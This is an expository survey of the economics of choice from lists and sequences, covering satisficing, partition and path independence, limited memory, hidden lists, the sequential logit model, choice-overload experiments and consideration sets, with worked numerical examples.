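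Taking the last option when nothing is good enough makes sense if the chooser cannot go back to earlier options. If she can, it would be sensible to choose the best one she has seen. Her choices would still satisfy partition independence, with all the satisfactory options tied at the top and the rest strictly ranked below them. The best rule for someone who can always go back and faces a fixed cost for each look has this form, so it also satisfies partition independence.

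Salant (2011) points out in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* that satisficing produces both primacy and recency effects. A satisfactory option gains from moving towards the front of the list because it may then come before other satisfactory options. Moving to the very end helps an unsatisfactory option, since the satisficer takes the last option if nothing on the list is good enough.

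Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *The Complexity of Shelflisting*, apply this to a shop arranging products on a shelf. If every customer is a satisficer who starts from the left, the shop should arrange the products from most to least profitable, starting from the left. If a less profitable product is immediately to the left of a more profitable one, swapping them affects only customers who reach the pair without having found anything satisfactory and who are satisfied with both. These customers now buy the more profitable product. This argument fails if some customers start from the right, and Yang and Dimitrov prove that finding the best arrangement then belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

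Whether choices can reveal satisficing depends on whether the observer sees the order and whether it changes. If he sees the order and it varies, the theorem gives him a strict test. If the order is hidden but never changes, a satisficer looks fully rational, as the employer with the alphabetical list did. If the order is hidden and can change from menu to menu, any choices are consistent with satisficing, since every option might be good enough and the satisficer might always have met the chosen one first. Caplin, Dean and Martin note that satisficing has testable implications for choice data only if the search order never changes.

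### When the observer does not see the order

An observer may know which graduate schools admitted a student but not the order in which she considered them. If he watches her choose from the menu A many times, he can collect every option she takes under some order in a set C(A). Rubinstein and Salant prove that if her choices from lists satisfy partition independence, then C satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. It does so because C(A) consists of all the options that tie for best in A. Each tied option is included because it comes first in some order and last in another.

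They also prove that any choice correspondence satisfying the weak axiom could have arisen in this way, for example from someone who always takes the first of the best options. Someone who seems indifferent may therefore be applying a definite rule to options whose order changes.

The weak axiom does not, however, imply partition independence. A person who always takes the second option on a list satisfies the first but not the second. Each option on the menu comes second in some order, so C(A) is always the whole of A and the weak axiom holds. But she takes b from (a, b, c) and c from (b, c), so deleting an option she didn't choose changes her choice, which violates partition independence.

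An observer can learn more from how often she chooses each option. Suppose the order is random, and the probabilities of the various orders do not depend on which options are available. If her choices satisfy partition independence, adding options to a menu can never make her more likely to choose an option that was already there. This is because, by the deletion condition, any order in which she picks option a from the larger menu is also one in which she picks a from the smaller. Conversely, if this property holds for every distribution of orders, her choices must satisfy partition independence. Rubinstein and Salant prove this by putting all the probability on a single order, which turns the property into the deletion condition.

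Even when this property holds, choices from pairs can be a poor guide to choices from larger menus. Suppose a, b and c tie, the chooser takes whichever comes first, and the order is equally likely to be (a, b, c) or (c, b, a). Each option is then chosen half the time from any pair. When all three are available, a and c are each chosen half the time and b never is, because it is always in the middle. Rubinstein and Salant show that the comparison between two options carries over from pairs to larger menus, for every distribution of orders, only if no more than two options ever tie.

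### Rules that do more than break ties

Some simple and plausible rules violate partition independence. One is to hold a current favourite and give it a bonus when comparing it with each new option. Salant calls this "maximizing with a bias" and likens the bonus to the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because they already have it. Formally, if y is the current favourite, with value u(y) and bonus s(y), then a new option x replaces it only if

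u(x) > u(y) + s(y).

Suppose the bonus is 1.5 for every option and the values are a = 10, b = 11 and c = 12. On the list (a, b, c), the chooser starts with a and replaces it only with an option worth more than 11.5, so she passes over b and ends up with c, the best option. If a, which she did not choose, is removed from the list, she starts with b. An option would then have to be worth more than 12.5 to replace it, so she ends up with b.

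Splitting the list after a can leave her even worse off. If she first chooses b from (b, c) and then compares a with b, in that order, she keeps a. She ends up with the worst of the three options, although reading the list straight through would have given her the best.

The theorem's proof shows where this rule goes wrong. In two-option lists, a and b appear to tie because whichever comes first is chosen, and the same is true of b and c. But c is chosen over a in either order, so c is better than a. The apparent ties are therefore not transitive, and no ranking can produce these choices.

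An observer who does not see the order can still detect this. Suppose every order is equally likely. When only b and c are available, whichever comes first wins, so each wins with probability one half. When a is available too, b wins only if it comes first, and c wins in the other four of the six orders. Adding a, the worst option, therefore raises c's probability from one half to two thirds. An inferior third camera similarly raised B's share in Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, but here the inferior option works by sometimes taking first place from b.

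Liu and Simonson had people go through ten products in much this way, deciding at each step whether to replace the product they had kept with the next one. Rubinstein and Salant report that, among those who bought the product they ended up with, about 14% bought the first on the list and 18% the second, compared with 10% each under an even split. A bonus for the current favourite could explain why early products did well. By itself, however, it should help the first product more than the second, which has to overcome the first product's bonus before it gets its own.

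Güney (2014), in *A theory of iterative choice in lists*, studies the general procedure behind such rules. The chooser keeps a "survivor", compares it with each new option in turn, and takes whichever option survives to the end. Güney gives conditions that identify this procedure when the observer sees the order of every list, and conditions that identify versions with primacy or recency. Anyone who follows the procedure satisfies one part of partition independence, because splitting off the last option never changes her choice. With the bonus of 1.5, for example, the winner of (a, b) is a, which then loses to c, just as on the whole list. Splitting the list earlier can change her choice.

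Order can affect the choice even without a bonus. Suppose the accountant would take the bank over the hospital, the hospital over the school, and the school over the bank, whichever of the two she sees first. Yang and Dimitrov prove that if she reads the three letters in turn and compares each job with her favourite so far, she always takes the last one. This happens because the third job beats whichever of the first two she prefers.

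Rubinstein and Salant describe several other rules that violate the deletion condition:

- *The first option as a reference point.* Someone picks the price furthest from the first one she sees, so from ($70, $50, $10, $100) she picks $10, but without the $70 option she picks $100.
- *Stopping at the first decline.* Someone reads on as long as each option is better than the last, so from options worth 3, 5, 4 and 9 she takes the 5, but without the 4 she goes on to the 9.
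- *Knockout rounds.* Someone pairs off neighbours, with any odd one out going through to the next round. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. From (a, b, c) she picks c, which sits out the first round and then beats a, but without a she picks b.

Violating the deletion condition can be rational. With four offers and no recall, the accountant's best rule led her to take the 0.6 from offers worth 0.66, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, in that order. If the 0.2 is removed and she knows in advance that there will be three offers, her first threshold falls from 0.695 to 0.625 because she has fewer offers to wait for, so she takes the 0.66. The deletion condition is reasonable for someone who can see the whole list or go back to earlier options, but not for someone who has to answer each offer as it arrives.

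### Simple rules and limited memory

Rubinstein and Salant describe what a person chooses from a list but, as *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* notes, do not model how her attention moves through it. Salant's 2011 paper models the process of reading a list and measures how much a chooser has to keep track of. She is always in one of a limited number of mental states. Each new option makes her either stop and choose or move to another state, and she has to choose when the list ends. The complexity of a choice rule is the smallest number of states needed to carry it out.

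A satisficer needs a single state, "still looking". Someone who always chooses the best option needs to remember the best one so far, so with 100 possible flights she needs nearly 100 states. She doesn't need a state for the best flight of all, because she can stop as soon as she sees it. Someone who always chooses the second best has to keep track of two flights, so she needs even more states.

Salant proves that choosing the best option is the simplest of the rules that ignore order, so any simpler rule must sometimes depend on order. He then shows that a person who wants as much value as possible on average, but can use only a few memory states, should follow a form of satisficing in which her thresholds shift with the options she has already seen. She mostly favours early options, but she may choose an option she would otherwise pass over if it comes last. She may also read the whole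 list and choose an option that is neither the best nor the last, which would never happen under optimal search with full recall or with none. She may do worse on a long list than on a shorter one contained in it.

These order effects are optimal once the effort of remembering is taken into account, so they don't show that the chooser is careless. But the argument depends on measuring that effort by the number of states. Salant acknowledges that searching for the next option or working out which options are available may also take effort, which his measure leaves out.

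### Following a hidden list

A person may also order the options herself, for example by starting with a familiar one, grouping similar ones, or beginning with the pair that is easiest to compare. In *List-rationalizable choice*, Yildiz (2016) asks whether an observer who sees only her choices from menus could tell that she was following such a list.

His chooser has room in her memory for one option. She has a single list of everything in X, and on any menu she goes through the available options in that order, keeping the winner of each comparison. Which of two options wins depends only on the pair, but the comparisons can run in a circle. Formally, if x is the last option on the menu S according to her list, then

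c(S) = c({c(S without x), x}).

If her comparisons do not run in a circle, she chooses the best option whatever her list, and is fully rational.

Yildiz looks for evidence that x comes after y on the list. If a person reached y after x, she would choose x from a menu containing both exactly when x wins on the menu without y and also beats y. So if she chooses x when either condition fails, or doesn't choose x when both hold, x must come after y. Yildiz then says that x is "revealed to follow" y. He proves that a person's choices could come from following one hidden list if and only if this relation has no cycles, such as x having to come after y and y after x.

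The accountant violated independence of irrelevant alternatives by choosing the bank job from all three but the hospital job over the bank job. She may still be following a hidden list. Suppose she also chooses the school over the hospital and the bank over the school. The bank wins from all three even though it loses to the hospital, so it is revealed to come after the hospital in the list. It is also revealed to come after the school, because she no longer chooses the bank when the school is removed from the full menu. This revealed order has no cycles, and her choices fit a list with the bank last. She rejects the hospital in favor of the school, then the school in favor of the bank. Her choices don't show whether the hospital or the school comes first.

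If she instead takes the hospital over the school, and everything else stays the same, no hidden list can account for her choices. The hospital now beats each of the others, so it would win on any list, yet she still takes the bank from all three. The bank is revealed to follow the hospital, as before. But the hospital is also revealed to follow the bank, because it wins on the menu without the bank, beats the bank, and is still not chosen from all three.

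Few choice functions pass the test once there are more than three options. With three options, 12 of the 24 possible functions pass, including the six that fit a ranking. For four options, *Essays on Bounded Rationality* (Petralia, 2022) reports joint work with Giarlotta and Watson that found 864 patterns of choice if the names of the options don't matter. One fits a ranking, ten fit a hidden list and 324 fit a model of limited attention. With 16 options, the share that fits a hidden list is below one in 10³⁸. Someone choosing haphazardly among many options would therefore be very unlikely to pass, but the full test requires a choice from every menu, and ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more.

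Yildiz also extends the test to people who do not always choose the same way. The list stays fixed, but chance affects each comparison. Suppose someone owns two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite, and is equally likely to choose either member of any pair. When all three are available, it seems natural for her to play Debussy half the time and each Beethoven recording a quarter of the time. A well-known model that gives each option a fixed weight would predict a third for each. A hidden list with Debussy at the end gives the natural answer, since either Beethoven recording has to win two even comparisons and Debussy only one. But if Debussy came first, it would have to win both comparisons, and the last Beethoven recording would be chosen half the time.

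Committees can also choose from lists. Under the amendment procedure, which Yildiz mentions as closely related to his model, a legislature votes between the first two proposals, then between the winner and the next proposal, and so on. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, whichever proposal comes last wins.

### Lists without an end

A chooser must decide by the time a finite list ends. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) study infinite sequences, such as a stream of recommendations, in which options from a finite set can repeat. Here the chooser must decide for herself when to stop. Their model requires that, on every possible sequence, she settles on a choice after seeing finitely many items, so nothing later can affect it.

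Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that for any such rule there is a single number k such that she always decides within the first k items, whatever the sequence. For example, someone who picks the first of three films to receive three recommendations always decides by the seventh recommendation. If she hasn't decided after six, each film has exactly two, so the next recommendation must bring one of them to three.

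To prove the general result, suppose there were no such k. Then we could list infinitely many sequences, each requiring her to see more items before deciding than the one before. Since there are only finitely many options, infinitely many of these sequences start with the same item. Infinitely many of those also share the same second item, and so on. The shared items, taken in order, form a new sequence, S*. By assumption, she decides after seeing some finite number of items in S*, say 50. But some of the listed sequences share those first 50 items and require her to see more than 50 before deciding. This is impossible, because she has seen the same 50 items in both cases.

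Bhardwaj and Chatterjee call a rule computable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry it out and always halts. A machine that halts has read only finitely many items, so the result above implies that every computable rule has a bound k. A machine with a fixed, finite number of states could then carry out the rule by storing the right response to each possible opening of length k, so unlimited memory is of no use. For the three films, there are at most 3⁷, or 2,187, openings of length seven.

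Choosing the best option that appears anywhere in an infinite sequence is not computable. Until the best option in X appears, it might still be the next item, so a machine would run forever on a sequence that never contains it. The same rule is computable on finite lists, because the chooser can remember the best option so far and take it when the list ends. There is still no common bound on how many items the chooser may need to examine, since lists can be of any length.

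The bound assumes that the number of options is finite and that the chooser must decide on every sequence, however improbable. If the items could be any whole number, she could read the first item, n, then look at n more and take the last of them. She would always stop, but no single k would cover every sequence. The second assumption excludes a sensible rule from a standard model of job search, in which a worker waits for a wage that reaches some threshold. If half of all offers reach it, the chance that he is still looking after 20 offers is less than one in a million, but it never falls to zero, and he would wait forever if every offer were too low. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee defend their requirement by arguing that waiting can become too costly or that a searcher who doesn't know the distribution may grow more pessimistic.

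Their own version of satisficing includes a limit on attention. The chooser has a ranking, a threshold option and a number k. She takes the first option that is at least as good as the threshold option, but if none of the first k items is, she takes the best of those. Suppose she ranks the options a, b, c, d from best to worst, her threshold option is b, and k is 2. If a sequence begins (c, d, a, a), she takes c and never reaches a. She always takes the first item if every option is good enough, and the best of the first k if only the top-ranked option is.

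Bhardwaj and Chatterjee show that three conditions identify this rule among the computable ones. They call an option decisive if the chooser always picks it when it appears among the items she looks at before deciding. The conditions apply to sequences in which she decides without meeting a decisive option. The first requires that an option she chooses from a larger collection is also her choice from a smaller one that contains it. The second rules out circular choices between pairs. Under the third, replacing one non-decisive item with another never makes her look further before she decides. Someone who takes the third item if she likes it, and otherwise the fifth, violates this condition, because what she finds in third place determines how far she looks.

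## When whole menus arrive one after another

Options often arrive one group at a time. A travel website shows hotels page by page, a shopper walks from one department to the next, and a college considers its applicants in rounds. The chooser can compare everything within a group, as the standard theory assumes, but her final choice may still depend on how the options are split into groups and which group comes first.

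### Path independence

Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied the rules that avoid this dependence. Let f(A) be the set of options that a person takes from a menu A. It may contain one option or several, as when a college admits a whole class, and some later authors also allow it to be empty. The rule f is path independent if, for any menus A and B,

f(A ∪ B) = f(f(A) ∪ f(B)),

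where A ∪ B contains everything that is in A or in B. Choosing from each menu and then from the winners gives the same result as choosing from everything at once. The condition resembles partition independence, but it applies to sets, so order cannot even break ties. A path-independent chooser also gets the same result if she carries her picks from A forward and compares them with everything in B.

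Someone who always buys the middle-priced item violates path independence. Suppose a shop sells notebooks at $1, $2, $3, $8 and $9. If she sees all five at once, she buys the $3 notebook. If the first page shows only the three cheapest, she picks the $2 notebook, then compares it with the other two on the next page and buys the $8 one, which is now the middle-priced option.

| How the shop presents the notebooks | What she buys |
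|---|---|
| All five at once | $3 |
| $1, $2, $3, then $8, $9, carrying her pick forward | $8 |
| $8, $9, then $1, $2, $3, carrying her pick forward | $2 |
| Two separate pages, then a choice between the two picks | $2 |
| One at a time, carrying her pick forward | $1 |

The shop can therefore sell her any notebook except the $9 one. Her rule may be sensible, because she may suspect that the cheapest notebooks are flimsy and the most expensive ones overpriced. She goes wrong by applying it to only part of the range and then ignoring the prices she has rejected. If she wrote down all five prices and could go back, she would buy the $3 notebook every time.

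A choice rule is path independent exactly when it meets two simpler conditions, which *On rational choice from lists of sets* (Koshevoy and Savaglio, 2021) calls heritage and outcast. Under heritage, an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. Under outcast, removing options that were not chosen doesn't change the choice. The notebook buyer violates both conditions. She chooses the $3 notebook from all five but the $2 notebook from the three cheapest. This violates heritage because the $3 notebook is still available, and outcast because only the $8 and $9 notebooks, which she hadn't chosen, were removed.

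To see the equivalence, suppose first that both conditions hold. If she takes an option from A ∪ B, then by heritage she would also take it from A or from B, so it reaches the final comparison. The options that don't reach it are therefore ones she would not take from A ∪ B, and by outcast, removing them does not change her choice.

Now suppose that f is path independent. Everything she takes from a large menu must have won in its own part, however the menu is split, and this gives heritage. For outcast, let B be a part of A that contains everything she takes from A. Putting A in place of both menus in the definition shows that f(f(A)) = f(A). Since f(A) is already in B,

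f(B) = f(f(A) ∪ B) = f(f(A) ∪ f(B)) = f(A ∪ B) = f(A).

*Stable sets of contracts in two-sided markets* (2021) gives this argument for outcast.

For a person who always takes exactly one option, each condition is the same as independence of irrelevant alternatives, so she is path independent only if she follows a strict ranking. Rules that take several options can be path independent in other ways. A college that admits the best q applicants is path independent, as *Sequential choice functions and stability problems* (2024) notes, because anyone among the best q overall is also among the best q in their own round. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* gives the example of a rule that takes the largest and the smallest item on every menu. This rule is path independent but violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. It takes both notebooks when they are priced at $1 and $2, but when a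 $3 notebook is added, it takes the $1 and $3 notebooks and drops the $2 one.

Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, cite Aizerman's result that a rule is path independent exactly when some set of rankings exists such that the rule chooses every option that comes top in at least one of them, and no others. A committee that shortlists each member's favourite candidate is therefore path independent, however much its members disagree. A rule that picks the most and least expensive items is too, because it can be described by two rankings by price, one ascending and one descending.

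Heritage is less compelling when options are worth more together. Suppose a shopper wants skis and boots but has no use for either alone. She buys both if she sees them together and neither if she sees only one, so she violates heritage. If the shop sells skis on one floor and boots on the next, and she decides floor by floor without looking ahead, she buys nothing. *A short way to stability* (2025) describes heritage as treating the options as substitutes, and notes that it sometimes fails. The shopper's wants are reasonable, so a violation of path independence does not by itself show that someone is irrational.

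### Never going back to what one has rejected

Koshevoy and Savaglio extend choice from lists to lists of sets, in which a list is a sequence of menus A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ with no options in common. They propose a standard of rationality called no-regret, under which a chooser never takes an option she has already passed over. To test this, we record what she takes from one list and then give her a new one. Its first menu contains everything she took, perhaps with some options she rejected, and its later menus contain only rejected options. She satisfies no-regret if she never takes a rejected option from such a list.

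Their main procedure carries earlier picks into the next menu. The chooser takes C₁ = f(A₁) from the first menu, and then at each later step

Cᵢ = f(Cᵢ₋₁ ∪ Aᵢ),

so that her final choice is Cₖ. A college might admit students in this way. It first considers the applicants who ranked it first, then those who ranked it second and whom their first choice turned down, and so on. Suppose it has two places and goes by exam scores. The first round brings scores of 90, 70 and 60, and the college provisionally accepts the 90 and the 70. The second brings 85 and 80, so it drops the 70 and ends with the 90 and the 85, the two it would have picked from all five.

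Koshevoy and Savaglio prove that this procedure satisfies no-regret exactly when the underlying rule f is path independent. Path independence is sufficient because it ensures that carrying picks forward leads to the same choice as considering all the options together. If some rejected options are added back to those picks, the resulting menu differs from the full set only in lacking some options she didn't choose, so by outcast her choice stays the same.

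For the converse, assume no-regret and let A be part of a larger menu B. Suppose she sees A first and then the rest of B. She carries only f(A) forward, so any option from A that she ends up with is in f(A). If she then sees the whole of B at once, by no-regret she takes nothing that she has just rejected, so anything she takes from A is again in f(A). This proves heritage. Outcast follows because, if some unchosen options disappear after she chooses from a menu, by no-regret she takes none of the unchosen ones that remain, and by heritage she keeps everything she chose.

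A college that admits every applicant who scores above the average of the group it is considering can regret its choices when applicants arrive in batches. From applicants scoring 90, 70 and 60, it keeps only the 90. It then compares that applicant with two new ones scoring 85 and 80. The average is now 85, so it again keeps only the 90. Had it considered all five together, the average would have been 77, and it would have admitted the 85 and the 80 as well.

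In another version, the college cannot withdraw an offer, so it ends up with everyone it has picked at any step. The same theorem holds, but no-regret now guarantees much less, because it covers only rejections and a college can still regret an acceptance. The college whose rule is to take the best two accepts the 90 and the 70 in the first round, and adds the 85 and rejects the 80 in the second. It then has three students, one of them weaker than an applicant it rejected. If the rounds had come in the opposite order, it would have taken the 80 instead of the 70. Theorists use the version with withdrawals to show that stable matchings exist, meaning assignments in which no applicant and college would both prefer each other to what they have.

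Koshevoy and Savaglio also study a shopper who chooses from each department separately and keeps everything she chose. She satisfies no-regret only if she sorts all goods into acceptable and unacceptable once and for all, and buys every acceptable one she sees. Buying only the best item in each department violates no-regret, because an item that lost in one department could win in another with weaker competition. In their remaining mechanism, the chooser compares whole groups and keeps those that no other group beats. Under some conditions on how she compares groups, no-regret again leads to a path-independent rule for single options.

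When every menu on the list holds one option, no-regret requires that an option chosen from a list also be chosen from any list of the same options that starts with it. Neither this condition nor partition independence implies the other. A satisficer who takes the last option when nothing is good enough satisfies partition independence but not no-regret, because she would pass over that option if it came first. Someone who gives every current favourite the same bonus violates partition independence but satisfies no-regret, because an option that was chosen from later in the list does at least as well when it has the bonus from the start.

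### When one group gets considered before another

A shopper may also buy something from the first group and never get to the second. Flores, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck (2018), in *Assortment Optimization under the Sequential Multinomial Logit Model*, study a model of this kind, a special case of one by Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid. Each product x has a weight u(x), which represents its appeal, and leaving without buying has a weight u₀. Let U be the sum of all these weights, and U₁ the total for the first group of products. The shopper buys x with probability

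u(x)/U if x is in the first group, and

(1 − U₁/U) × u(x)/U if it is in the second.

The factor in brackets is the probability that she buys nothing from the first group.

In their example, a shop stocks a well-known chocolate bar, which shoppers consider first, and its own cheaper bar, which they consider second. The bars have weights of 100 and 40, and u₀ is 1. The shop then adds a more expensive version of its own bar, with weight 60, to the second group.

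| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known bar | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| Shop's cheaper bar | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Shop's dearer bar | not stocked | 15.0% |
| No purchase | 20.8% | 25.2% |

The cheaper bar sells better after gaining a competitor. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. More shoppers also leave with nothing. The order matters too. If shoppers considered the shop's own bars first, the well-known bar's share would halve to 25% and the cheaper bar's would double to 20%.

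The regularity violation arises because U includes both groups even while the shopper is considering the first. The new bar makes her less likely to settle for the well-known one, and so more likely to reach the second group. If she could see only the first group at that stage, only u₀ and the weight of the well-known bar would determine whether she bought it, and the new bar could only take sales from the cheaper one. The model is therefore better suited to a shelf where shoppers notice one brand first than to a second page of results they have not opened. Flores and colleagues say it can apply when all the products are in sight.

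Flores and colleagues use the model to work out what a shop should stock, and find that adding a product that earns more per sale can reduce revenue. Suppose the shop stocks only one product, which is in the first group, has weight 10 and earns $10, with u₀ still at 1. The shop makes an average of $9.09 per customer. If it adds a second-group product with weight 2 that earns $12, the average falls to $8.12, because some customers who would have bought the first product move on to the second group, and many of them then buy nothing. Flores and colleagues prove that the best selection always includes, within each group, every product that earns more than some cutoff, but the cutoffs can differ between groups.

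The chocolate figures are invented. Flores and colleagues cite, as evidence for the pattern, an experiment by Doyle and others in a British grocery store. The share of shoppers choosing a cheap own-brand tin of baked beans rose from 19% to 33% when a more expensive tin from the same brand was added. This is evidence that choices can violate regularity, but it does not show that shoppers considered one group of tins before another.

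### Splitting a large menu into rounds

Dividing a menu can also help a chooser who copes badly with large ones. Caliari and Petri consider someone who shortlists every option that seems close enough to the best, then picks from the shortlist at random, with better options more likely. Suppose she can tell an option worth 10 from one worth 9 when she sees only those two, but not when a third, worth 6, is also there. She shortlists only the 10 from the smaller menu, but both the 10 and the 9 from the larger one. Adding an option that she never takes therefore makes her choose worse on average. Caliari and Petri prove that, for choosers of this type, choice overload, a harmful violation of regularity, occurs exactly when the shortlisting rule violates heritage. The rule in this example violates heritage because the 9 makes the shortlist on the larger menu but not on the smaller one.

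*Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices* (Besedeš, Deck and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people choose better from 16 lotteries if they see only four at a time. A deck of 100 cards contained 12 types of card in known proportions. Each lottery listed some of these types and paid $25 if a randomly drawn card was one of them. The best lottery paid off about 80% of the time and the worst about 34%. Anyone who wants more money should prefer the best one, whatever their attitude to risk, so the experimenters could tell who had chosen correctly.

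The participants were 111 members of an online panel, with an average age of 48. Each completed each of three formats once, in random order. In one, all 16 lotteries appeared together. In the elimination format, participants picked one of four lotteries, which then appeared alongside three new ones, and so on for five rounds. In the tournament format, they picked one lottery from each of four separate groups and then chose among those four.

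| Format | Chose the best lottery | Average loss in chance of winning | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 23% | 14 points | 89 seconds |
| Elimination | 25% | 14 points | 124 seconds |
| Tournament | 36% | 12 points | 142 seconds |

People chose the best lottery significantly more often with the tournament than with elimination or with all the options shown at once, and elimination did no better than showing everything at once. Education beyond high school was associated with an increase of about 20 percentage points in the chance of choosing the best lottery, which was larger than the tournament's advantage over showing everything at once.

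People found the best of four lotteries in 47% of rounds, about twice as often as they found the best of 16. Besedeš and colleagues call this consistent with choice overload, but a random guess would also be right more often with four options (25%) than with 16 (6%). The tournament result is better evidence of overload because participants had to find the best of all 16.

If each participant had misjudged the lotteries in the same way every time, she would have been following a ranking, though a mistaken one, and the formats would have led her to the same choice. At least some of the errors must therefore have varied from round to round or depended on the format. Suppose that a participant finds the best lottery on the screen with probability p, independently in each round. In the tournament she needs to do so twice, which has probability p². Under elimination she needs to do so once if the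 best lottery arrives in the last round, but five times if it is there from the start, and the overall probability is

(4/16)p⁵ + (3/16)(p⁴ + p³ + p² + p).

With the success rates observed in single rounds, these formulas predict success rates of 23% for the tournament and 16% for elimination. People would therefore do better in the tournament even if their errors came from simple carelessness. But actual success rates were higher than predicted in both formats, so the errors were not independent.

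Besedeš and colleagues attribute part of the gap to status quo bias. They estimate that under elimination, people were as likely to choose a lottery they had picked in the previous round as a new one whose chance of paying off was about 10 percentage points higher (80% rather than 70%, for example). This resembles the bonus for a current favourite in Salant's model. Part of the estimate could instead reflect repeated misjudgement, since someone who overrates a lottery once may well overrate it again. In the tournament final, every lottery has already won a round, so none has this advantage over the others.

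The tournament was the most successful format, but participants liked it least. When asked to rank the three formats, 59 put seeing everything at once first, while 23 put the tournament first and 56 put it last. The experimenters used the rankings to select the format for a fourth choice, which gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. Of the 30 people who had done best in the tournament, 73% still preferred seeing everything at once.

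Besedeš and colleagues conclude that people may pick a format that leads them to choose badly. But the tournament took 53 seconds longer on average and raised the chance of winning $25 by only about two percentage points, an expected 50 cents. Since the experimenters paid out for just one of the four choices, the gain was worth about 13 cents, and many people might reasonably prefer to save the time. Saving time cannot explain why those who did best in the tournament were especially keen to avoid it, and the extra time people had spent on it did not predict which format they preferred. But people had tried each format once and had learned only what they won, so they had little way of knowing which suited them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload* (2012), people were less likely to prefer elimination to seeing everything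 at once if elimination had taken them relatively long, and more likely if they had chosen well in it.

### Two options at a time

*Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* proposes splitting menus as finely as possible. A website would show two products, then the one the customer picked alongside a new one, and so on. The paper assumes that consumers have a fixed ranking but notice only a random subset of the options on each menu and choose the best one they notice. It also assumes that they choose more accurately from smaller menus and that mistakes in different rounds are independent.

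Let r be the probability of picking the best of three options shown together, and q the probability of picking the better of two. An option in the first pair has to win twice to be chosen, so pairwise presentation is better when q² > r. If people pick the best of three 70% of the time, they must get pairs right at least 84% of the time for pairwise presentation to do better.

In the paper's numerical example, a consumer likes coffee best, then juice, then tea. When she sees all three, she overlooks coffee 40% of the time and picks it the other 60%. When she sees coffee in a pair, she picks it 90% of the time. If coffee is in the first pair, she has to pick it twice, so she ends up with it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If it comes last, she has to pick it only once, so she gets it 90% of the time. The format would therefore favour late options even among consumers with no bias towards new things.

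The paper also argues that limited attention by itself makes pairwise presentation better, as long as removing an unnoticed option never makes the consumer less likely to notice exactly the same set of other options. This does not follow. Suppose she notices each drink with probability 0.4, independently of the rest, and looks again if she notices none. This meets the condition, but she picks coffee 51% of the time when she sees all three drinks and only 39% of the time when coffee is in the first of two pairs. Even with the drinks in random order, she picks coffee only 47% of the time under pairwise presentation. Pairwise presentation helps only if it improves her attention to each option enough to make up for the extra chances to overlook the best one.

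Choosing one of 16 options through pairwise comparisons takes 15 comparisons, however the pairs are arranged. A further argument for pairs, that they take less total effort, is based on the number of stages, which is four, rather than the number of comparisons. Whether 15 comparisons take less effort than choosing from all 16 options at once depends on how fast effort grows with the size of the menu.

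The paper reports no data, since its figures for coffee, tea and juice are hypothetical, and it leaves an experiment for future work. The closest evidence comes from Besedeš and colleagues, who tested an elimination format that also carried each winner into the next round and found no clear benefit. They used groups of four rather than pairs, so this is not a direct test. But pairs would require 15 rounds instead of five, which would give an early favourite more chances to benefit from any status quo bias.

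A knockout, in which winners meet only other winners, would avoid much of this problem. The best of 16 options would have to win four comparisons. If mistakes were independent and the best lottery won at least 70% of its pairings, a knockout would beat the 23% success rate for seeing all 16 lotteries at once. If each winner instead faced the next lottery in a random order, the best one would have to win about 79% of its pairings to match that rate, even with no bias towards the current favourite.

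## Choosing after seeing only part of the menu

People who face a long menu often look at only some of the options. The 131 students in the law-journal survey by Rubinstein and Salant could read only three of the seven papers. If they had picked at random, about 43% would have read each paper, but they favoured papers at the start of the list.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
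| Students who would read it | 79% | 61% | 54% | 39% | 14% | 20% | 34% |

There are 35 ways to pick three papers from seven, but 39% of the students picked papers 1, 2 and 3, and another 19% picked the first, the middle and the last.

Habits like these could make an option more popular when others join the menu. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who gets an alphabetical list of candidates, evaluates three and picks the best of those. Suppose the fifth candidate is the best of all, so every employer who interviews her hires her. On a list of seven she has the worst place, and if employers sample as the students did, only 14% interview her. If two weaker candidates with names late in the alphabet also apply, she is in the middle of a list of nine. If employers pick the middle candidate as often as the students did on the shorter list, 39% interview her. Adding two weaker candidates has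 then nearly trebled her chance of being hired, which violates regularity. This is an extrapolation, since Rubinstein and Salant did not try a list of nine and the students only said what they would read.

The best candidate gains here only because her place in the list improves. Marchant and Sen (2023), in *Stochastic choice with bounded processing capacity*, study a chooser who can examine only k options and picks them at random. If k is three, the chooser finds the best of seven options 3/7 of the time but the best of nine only 3/9 of the time, so additions always hurt the best option. They can still help a mediocre one. Suppose k is two and the chooser ranks a above b and b above c. When only a and b are available, she sees both and never takes b. When c is added, she is equally likely to see each of the three pairs, and she takes b when she sees b and c, which happens a third of the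 time.

### What a choice reveals when some options go unseen

Dean (2022, lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I*) notes that since the 1960s marketing researchers have used the idea of a consideration set, the options a chooser looks at. The evidence includes consumers' own accounts, observation of shoppers in supermarkets and, more recently, eye tracking and internet search data. Let E(A) be the part of the menu A that a person considers. She chooses the option in E(A) that she likes best.

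If she chooses x, she prefers x to everything else in E(A), but we cannot infer from her choice how she would rank x against the rest of the menu. An employer who interviews candidates 1, 4 and 7 and hires candidate 1 has shown that she prefers 1 to 4 and to 7. She might think candidate 5 far better if she met him. An observer who does not know whom she interviewed cannot identify any candidate she ranks below candidate 1.

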